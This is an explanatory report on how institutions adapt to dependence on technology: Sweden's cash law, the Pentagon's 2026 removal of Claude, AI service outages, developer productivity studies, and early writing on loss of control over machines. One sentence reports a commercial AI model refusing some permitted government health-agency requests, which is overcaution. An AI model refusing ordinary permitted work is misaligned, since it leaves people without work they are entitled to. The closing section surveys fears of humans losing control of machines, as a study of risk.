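In 2016 the Riksbank called for a law requiring banks to provide cash services. A parliamentary committee proposed one in 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. Banks with more than 70 billion kronor in deposits from the Swedish public must offer cash withdrawals and let businesses deposit their takings. At most 0.3% of the population, or about 31,000 people, may live more than 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. The adaptation lag, counted from the Riksbank's call, was about five years. Cash had taken about twice that long to fall from 39% of purchases to 9%.

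The law did not require shops to accept the cash. In March 2023, a government inquiry into the state's role in payments found too little need for a digital krona, an electronic currency that the Riksbank would issue. In December 2024, another inquiry proposed that some public bodies and private sellers be required to accept cash, and the Riksbank urged the government to go ahead with the proposal.

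By then the argument had changed, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made Swedish officials worry about sabotage and cyberattacks that could stop card payments for everyone. In November 2024 the government sent households a brochure on crisis and war, advising them to keep at least a week's supply of cash in different denominations. The Riksbank also advised people to have several ways to pay.

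The Riksbank worked with banks, card companies and retailers to make offline card payments possible for essential goods such as food, medicine and fuel, with a target date of 1 July 2026. When a customer pays offline, the shop's terminal checks the card's chip and the customer's code, stores the purchase and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. Until then nobody can check that the customer has enough money, so either the shop or the bank has to accept some losses.

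Offline payment suits a population that carries cards and little cash, and it needs no separate supply of banknotes. But it still depends on parts of the electronic system, so it helps when the network fails but not when the terminals fail or the power stays off for long.

Cash payments also depend on automated systems. In July 2021 an attack on an American software supplier disabled the tills at Coop, one of Sweden's largest grocery chains, which had to close most of its 800 or so shops. Customers could not pay with banknotes either, because staff could not ring up the goods. Cash machines also need electricity and a working connection, so the advice to keep notes at home matters.

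If cards stopped working when 8% of purchases were in cash, shops would also have to handle about 12 times as many cash purchases as usual, with their usual staff and change. Sweden has therefore done more to ensure that people can get cash than that they can spend it in an emergency. A household with some notes at home and a food shop nearby that takes them could probably manage for a week, but the country as a whole could not switch to cash overnight and carry on as normal. A duty on food shops and pharmacies to accept cash would help most if they also had to keep tills that work without a network, and practised using them.

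### Why these institutions acted in time

The Center listed the "unmovable deadline" among the reasons why so many countries cooperated. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury pointed out that because firms knew exactly when trouble might come, they could also plan how to keep working until someone fixed it. The FAA, by contrast, has often missed or moved its own deadlines for replacing old equipment.

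The fault was also easy to recognise, because an engineer could set a clock forward and see whether a machine failed. By contrast, the makers of leaded petrol could spend decades arguing over how much lead was harmful. Each organisation could repair its own systems, and nobody had to change how they lived.

Managers' incentives usually discourage preparing for a rare failure, but they encouraged it in the case of the year 2000 date fault. Quiggin notes that anyone who advised waiting would be blamed if a system failed, while anyone who advised repairs could take the credit if nothing happened. He uses this to explain why organisations spent too much, but it also explains why they paid for repairs in time.

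State unemployment systems show what happened when these pressures went away. The states met the 2000 deadline even though their programs were as old as anyone's. Over the next twenty years they had no deadline for replacing those programs, and 28 states had not done so when the pandemic began. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office reported that states lacked money for new systems and had trouble running old and new ones side by side.

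Sweden had no deadline. Its first step, a law on cash, took effect a year before the invasion of Ukraine, so the threat of war does not explain it. Early concern was mostly about people excluded by electronic payment. As the security outlook changed, the concern widened to include people who never used cash, because a failure of card payments would hurt them too. The new outlook also gave the government a reason to act while the electronic system was still working well.

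Swedish legislators could act fairly cheaply because parts of the cash system had survived. Notes were still valid, and cash machines and security vans were still running. Roughly one purchase in ten was still made in cash, so shops and banks had some practice handling it. Legislators could therefore require banks to keep up a service they already knew how to provide. If cash had disappeared completely, the government would have had to pay for new machines, transport and training before it could require anyone to use them.

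## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Sweden took about five years to pass its law on cash. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's large language model Claude, which its staff relied on in wartime. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the deadline on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It did so because of a dispute over contract terms, not because anyone had decided that it depended too much on AI.

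### How Claude became the only frontier model on classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed history. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

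Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Yet in February 2026 the classified networks had only two large generative models, and only Claude was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. A defence official said this was because Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud capacity, while the other three companies had closer ties to other cloud providers.

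The Pentagon therefore had four suppliers under contract but only one frontier model that it could use for classified work. This dependence formed in less than two years, and when the dispute became public, the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Claude.

### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

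On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon denied wanting to use Claude for either purpose. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned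 with President Trump, Thayer similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026) that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

If the law already bars both uses, Anthropic's restrictions would have made little difference to the Pentagon, so the disagreement was probably over surveillance that the law allows. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) provides some support for this. According to one anonymous source, Michael made a last-minute offer that would have required Anthropic to allow analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

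Michael also worried about dependence, fearing that Claude might stop working mid-mission. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. But a model can refuse a request without its maker intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

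On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms within three days. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Two days later the Pentagon announced that the label applied "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026).

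The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the Pentagon banned its contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. This requirement is good evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, because officials apparently thought a sudden stop would be worse than six more months with a supplier they had called a security risk.

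### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

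On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority did not require proof of malice, because it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates that changed it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* says the court's reading covers any supplier whose actions could limit functions the government considers operationally necessary. Defence contractors must still treat the ban as binding, despite the California ruling.

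Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

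### What the Pentagon had to replace

Replacing the model itself was the easier part of the removal. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, said that swapping one model for another was simple, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It had no direct connection to weapons, so engineers could remove it without redesigning any of them.

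The data connections needed more work. Operators had to change how they fed information to a model and how they shared data with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude. They then had to check that the new model performed as the military expected.

Any replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take many months.

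Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, was harder to change. Analysts used Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, then used Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Maven also contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software.

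Finally, regular users had to change their habits. They had learned which of Claude's answers to check, but a new model makes different mistakes. Kahn worried that for a while they would check for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

Some staff delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting a settlement before the deadline. This was a reasonable gamble for one office, since a settlement would have made the switch unnecessary, but if every office had waited, the Pentagon would have reached the deadline unprepared.

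Small firms responded to the ban sooner. Within days, ten defence companies backed by one investor had cut back their use of Claude for defence work and begun to replace it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They probably had fewer systems to change and fewer approvals to get.

### The forecasts and the actual time

The forecasts made early in 2026 differed partly because they measured different things.

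| Source | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the dispute, in Defense One | Getting an equally powerful model onto classified networks | Three months or longer |
| The same people | Replacing what Claude did | Twelve months or longer |
| Joe Saunders, head of the security company RunSafe, in Air Force Times | Certifying a new system in place of an existing one | 12 to 18 months |
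| Hegseth's deadline | Ending the use of Claude | Six months |
| The Pentagon's announcement of 5 October | Ending the use of Claude | Just over seven months |

The Pentagon missed its deadline for removing Claude by more than five weeks and has not explained why. It still finished well before the longer forecasts predicted, partly because alternatives were available early. The Pentagon approved xAI for classified work in the same week as the order, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban.

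The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude, but it may not have replaced everything Claude did by then, so the forecast of twelve months or longer could still be right for some tasks. On 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

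The BBC's sources gave a different account in early October, in a report that MyJoyOnline carried as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. They also said Claude was part of Maven, where staff had used it for intelligence work.

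Both accounts could be true. The BBC's report does not explicitly say that Maven was still running Claude in that last week, so the recent use may have been on other systems among the 10% that Michael said remained. Some of the sources were former officials or contractors, whose knowledge may have been out of date. But Michael had a reason to present the move as nearly finished, and the tests reported in June leave little time for Maven to have moved "months" before September. He also did not explain what his 90% counted. If the Pentagon moved its simplest systems first, the last 10% could have included much of the difficult work.

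It is unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude entirely. Its statement that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", which also appears in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, seems to cover every use. But when a CNBC interviewer asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out only "war activities" and supply chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In August the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding security flaws.

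### What leaving cost

The Pentagon does not seem to have published the total cost of the change, and users disagree about how the replacements compare with Claude. In the spring, an IT contractor said that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael later said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending his own policy and the contractor opposed it, but the models had also changed between the two statements.

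Another official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. The time comparison is one person's estimate and is weak evidence of how good Claude is compared with its rivals.

The move was also easier than it would have been after a sudden failure. Claude kept working while engineers installed its replacements, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt on 27 February and switched Claude off, the Pentagon would have had no frontier model in regular use on its classified networks the day before a war began.

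### Several suppliers as a remedy

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He pointed out that the company with the best model changes often, so a military with only one supplier could end up with an outdated model. The Pentagon now wants models from several suppliers.

If the dispute was the first good evidence of the problem, the adaptation lag was only about seven months. The Pentagon moved this quickly in large part because there was a direct order with a deadline and rival products were already on sale. A stricter count would start in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed contracts with four companies but had only one frontier model running on its classified networks.

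A second supplier becomes a fallback only once its model has security approval, a connection to the right data and users who have practised with it. Each extra model adds to this work, because engineers have to test important workflows on every model and repeat the tests when one changes. A budget office could easily keep the second contract but cut the tests.

Having several suppliers also helps less if they all set the same conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the order that he shared Anthropic's "red lines". OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms but added limits on surveillance after the public and its own staff protested. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. A buyer who wants a model without such limits may therefore have fewer alternatives than there are companies.

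Rival models may also share faults. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose workings people cannot fully inspect. If so, replacing Claude with another such model leaves most of that risk in place. The concession does not show how often different models make the same mistake. Measuring that would require giving them the same tasks.

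Suppose two models each misread 4% of satellite images, and an analyst uses one to check the other. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread about 16 images in 10,000 ($0.04^2 = 0.0016$). Now suppose that 1% of images contain something that always fools both models, such as an unfamiliar kind of camouflage, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each model still misreads 4% overall, but both now misread about 109 images in 10,000, nearly seven times as many. Adding a third model with the same weakness could not bring the number below 100.

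The Pentagon also still relies on Maven, which Palantir operates, whichever models run inside it. If a platform fails, all the models on it can become unavailable. Separate AI companies also sometimes have outages at the same time.

### Whether people could have done the work by hand

The Pentagon replaced one supplier with another but did not try a general return to manual work, so its experience provides little evidence about whether such a return was possible.

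The only direct evidence comes from one official, who said in the spring that some tasks Claude had handled, such as searching large data sets, had gone back to people using tools like Microsoft Excel. At least some staff could therefore still do some of the work. The official did not say how long it took them or how much they left undone.

Many of the skills had probably survived. Claude had been on classified networks for less than two years, so most experienced analysts must have learned their jobs without it.

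The amount of work may have been a bigger obstacle. Michael had said that a machine could bring together far more intelligence than a human analyst. If commanders had come to expect that much, the same number of analysts could not have supplied it by hand, even if they remembered the method well. The Pentagon could test this by switching off every model for a day in a training exercise and counting the reports its analysts finished and the targets they misidentified.

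Some managers, however, are requiring staff to use AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn to use it. If that rule spreads, fewer people will practice doing the work without a model, even as the Pentagon gains more AI suppliers.

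## AI services at work, 2025 to 2026: reliance, outages and withdrawals

An office can use an AI service all day without depending on it, as long as its staff could do the work without the service or wait until it came back. The Pentagon had to find out how much it relied on Claude because it was ordered to remove the service. Most other employers have had only short outages to show them how much they rely on AI. Software development offers some of the best evidence, because programmers took up AI early and much of their work leaves a public record.

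### Heavy use and finished work

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, combines records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers made 180% more commits (saved changes to code) with AI tools, which ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

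If all these tools disappeared and the developers went back to their earlier pace, commits would fall by 64% (from 2.8 times the old level to 1), but releases would fall by only 23% (from 1.3 times to 1). Counting commits, or hours spent with AI, can therefore exaggerate what the software's users would lose. Releases would fall by more than 23% if the developers could no longer work as they did before.

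### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two experiments on how AI affects programmers' speed. In both, experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks in the first experiment took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%.

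The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In February, METR (2026) said the results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

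An invented example shows how this distorts the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI, and the measured saving drops to 7%.

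In METR's raw figures, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, for the reason in the example. The first experiment may have had a milder form of the same problem. In the forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that they had avoided submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

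The refusals show that some developers strongly dislike working without AI, but not that they are unable to. Some refusals may also have been about money, because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Developers in the first experiment misjudged AI's effect, so the tenfold difference may be an exaggeration. But if employers start setting deadlines that assume such a task takes two hours, losing AI would harm even a team that had kept all its skills.

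The experiment also shows how it can become harder to get evidence about leaving a technology. The US government could compare two keyboards in 1956 because typists were available to test both. METR's developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most could probably still program without AI, but METR struggled to recruit people willing to do so for half their tasks. METR is considering better pay, which would probably help, as well as shorter experiments and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose.

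### Learning a new skill with AI

Experienced developers learned to program before AI assistants existed, but beginners may learn with one from the start. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether using one affects what people learn. The 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

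The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, so they had more practice at debugging.

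Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used AI | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
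| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. This suggests that using AI does not have to prevent learning. But participants chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more curious. The groups are also tiny. Random assignment supports the overall gap of 17 points but does not prove that any of these habits would help someone else.

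Participants took the quiz immediately after about an hour of learning. They did not need to know Trio for their jobs, and a programmer who did would probably go back and study it. However, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect more harm to learning from agents, which do more of the work without the user's involvement. They ran the study through an Anthropic fellowship programme, but the main result hardly serves the company's commercial interest.

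Shen and Tamkin had a different form of METR's problem in their early trials. In one, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings.

It would be much harder to find out whether beginners across a whole profession are learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use do not settle this question, because they show what people did with AI, not what they can do without it. In one set of data, students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they could not. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so AI may not explain the gap.

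### Counting outages

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counts outages from user complaints on its website Downdetector. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six days of major disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. On average, each service had a major disruption on about 14% of the 90 days in the 2026 quarter.

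Ookla counts a day as a major disruption if a service gets more than ten times its own median number of daily complaints, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). This measure depends on how many people use a service and how readily they complain, as well as on how often it fails. Claude had almost no complaints in early 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. If those months kept its median at ten complaints a day, for example, 101 complaints would count as a major disruption, and Claude could reach that number by gaining users, without becoming less reliable. ChatGPT may become less reliable without recording more major disruptions, since a service that always gets many complaints needs a very large failure to reach ten times its usual number.

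Claude therefore accounts for most of the increase, and part of its share may be due to growth in its use. The other three services had 12 such days in early 2026, at least twice as many as a year earlier, so disruptions probably became more common. The figures also don't measure how long each disruption lasted or how much work it stopped.

Some outages begin with a change to a live system, as the FAA's did. In one case, OpenAI mistakenly sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, and people had trouble loading ChatGPT's website for about 40 minutes. In another, a configuration update that was incompatible with one of OpenAI's internal services disrupted ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's service for outside developers twice in one morning.

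### The overlapping failures of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Grok was down for three and a half hours from 6:30 a.m. Pacific time. Its owner, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre. Claude started returning errors at about the same time as Grok went down and recovered by 9:16. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error at OpenAI kept some people out of ChatGPT and Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17, and that a second period of errors followed.

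The three failures may have been connected. ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’* notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at one of SpaceX's data centres. SpaceXAI apologised that day to "compute partners" it did not name. Anthropic attributed its outage only to an infrastructure issue, and the big cloud companies reported no downtime. Some observers suggested that people who had lost Grok and Claude overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it, but the routing error at least partly explains OpenAI's trouble. None of the companies has confirmed a common cause.

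Even if the timing that morning was a coincidence, a second supplier can fail as a fallback in two ways. Both AI companies may run their models in the same building, which a customer cannot easily find out. The second supplier may also lack capacity for the first one's customers. Suppose two services each handle 100,000 requests a minute and have capacity for 130,000. If one fails and 40% of its requests move to the other, the other receives 140,000 and starts to fail as well. A firm that had tested its second supplier on an ordinary day would not have discovered this shortage.

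### What happened to work when AI stopped

Nobody seems to have measured how much work the failures of 3 September delayed. The best measurement of other outages comes from a niche kind of programming, automated trading on Ethereum, a public network for digital currency. *AIDA* (2026) compares activity on Ethereum with a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI suppliers. Traders there run programs that profit from small price differences, and the network records both when someone installs a new program and when an existing one trades.

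During hours when OpenAI had an outage, traders installed 32% fewer new private programs than expected (confidence interval 6% to 52%). The decline remained after allowing for failures at cloud companies, which could have stopped the installations directly. Programs that were already running traded as usual during outages at any of the AI suppliers. These traders apparently used AI to build their programs but did not need it to run them.

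Much of the missing work may only have been delayed. Installations rose to about twice their normal level after an outage, measured over a period as long as the outage itself. This estimate is very uncertain, but a rebound of that size would make up for everything lost. These traders probably use automation more heavily than most office workers, so the 32% figure is a poor guide to an insurance office or a school.

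In 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian programmers on GitHub that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work, although they closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests for changes). The output of less experienced programmers improved.

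The Italian result is evidence that programmers did not depend on ChatGPT in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about 2026. ChatGPT was only a few months old when the ban began, so programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. Other AI coding tools also stayed available, and people could get around the block by disguising their location.

### What European financial rules require

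Most employers can decide for themselves how to prepare for losing an AI service. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports analysts' advice to arrange and test a fallback in advance, such as a second model, a reduced service or a temporary return to manual work. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC warns that, as far as he knows, a firm cannot carry its login credentials or a half-finished conversation over to another model. He also advises checking the output after a service returns, since the same input can produce different answers.

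The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms use outside technology suppliers. A firm must have a documented exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The firm must also test the systems behind these functions at least once a year and keep a register of its technology contracts.

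The Act's definition of technology services is broad enough to cover a model that a bank uses over the internet, although the Act does not single out AI. Whether the bank needs an exit plan depends on what the model does. It would probably need one for a model that screens payments for fraud, because losing the model could seriously disrupt its business, but probably not for a chatbot that helps staff word their emails. The law's distinction is roughly the same as the one between heavy use and dependence.

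European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical to the whole financial sector, which lets them inspect it and recommend changes. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host AI models, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank has to plan for losing a model that supports a critical function, whether or not the model's maker is on the list.

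The EU's rules were in place before most of the outages that Ookla counted. The EU had written them for technology suppliers in general, with cloud computing very much in mind, so it did not have to wait for evidence about AI. Other institutions could do the same where a new technology creates a familiar kind of risk.

The exit plans mainly cover replacing a supplier. A bank could satisfy much of the requirement by showing that it can move its fraud screening from one AI model to another. If it took the service in-house instead, it could run a model on its own computers rather than return to manual work. The Act also requires plans for keeping critical functions running during a disruption. A bank might include manual work in those plans, but no rule specifically requires it to keep enough people who can do the job by hand.

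### Brief outages and a shrinking fallback

Most AI outages so far have lasted minutes or hours, and people have gone back to work afterwards. Yu argues that AI usually speeds up a business application and is seldom a core part of it. The Ethereum evidence fits this view, since existing programs kept running and most of the missing work seems to have been done later. On this evidence, programmers rely heavily on AI but do not yet depend on it, at least when an outage lasts an afternoon and nothing urgent is due.

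Short outages are a weak test of a fallback, because the sensible response is often to wait. A programmer who answers emails for two hours until Claude returns has not shown that they can work without it, or practised doing so. If the service disappeared for three months, the team would need another supplier or people who can write and debug code themselves.

A team's ability to work without AI could shrink even if the team stays the same size. Suppose that 15% of its programmers leave each year and the firm replaces them all, but only half of the newcomers learn to debug without AI. (In Shen and Tamkin's table, 12 of the 24 people used AI in ways associated with low quiz scores, though an hour-long quiz can't predict how people's skills will develop over a career.) After seven years, 66% of the team could still work without AI, and the share would eventually settle at 50%. If the firm also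 hired only half as many newcomers, the number who could work without AI would fall to 49% of the original team after seven years and eventually to 25%.

Weak training and low hiring therefore both reduce the number of people who can code without AI, although firms may cut entry-level hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. The decline is slow enough to correct if someone notices it. A firm could teach debugging without AI in the first year, or ask newcomers to explain the code AI writes for them. It may also need fewer people who can code without AI than it once did, if it can safely postpone new features and only has to keep existing software running.

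As with the Pentagon's analysts, a trial without AI, perhaps for a week, would show how much a team can still do. The newest programmers should do some of the debugging alone, since the experienced ones could otherwise hide what the newer ones can't do. METR's experience suggests that many developers would object. A week of slower work also costs money, but the best time for the test is now, while teams still have plenty of people who learned to program without AI and can teach the others any skills they turn out to lack.

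## From dependence to permanent loss of control: the long-term argument and its critics

A software team that has forgotten how to debug without AI can hire someone who still knows how. Those who fear a permanent loss of control worry about a world where nobody is left to hire, or where hiring such a person would change nothing because people no longer decide how the systems run. Novelists raised this fear before engineers did. No one has observed such a world, so this argument depends more on its premises and less on measurement than the argument about dependence does.

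### Butler, Forster and Wiener

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has banned machines. Centuries earlier, a scholar there had argued that machines were evolving much faster than people and would end up ruling them. This would not require a rebellion, because people already spent their lives feeding and mending machines. He also claimed that humanity would die out in six weeks if it lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more. He convinced his readers, who destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler was writing satire, but he saw that people could lose control of machines by finding them useful. He also imagined a whole country giving up machines together, an option that a firm or person acting alone doesn't have.

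E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) adds the loss of knowledge. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Each engineer knows only part of the Machine, and nobody alive understands all of it. When the music and the bathwater start to go bad, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. Eventually the equipment that repairs the Machine breaks down. When the Machine stops, everyone who relies on it dies, and only a few exiles on the surface survive. In this story, dependence leads to collapse instead of lasting rule by machines, because the Machine cannot maintain itself.

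In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added the problem of speed. He was answering people who dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed that humans could always correct a machine they had made. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but argued that this might take them much longer than the machine took to act, so human criticism of the machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Programs that played draughts could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training.

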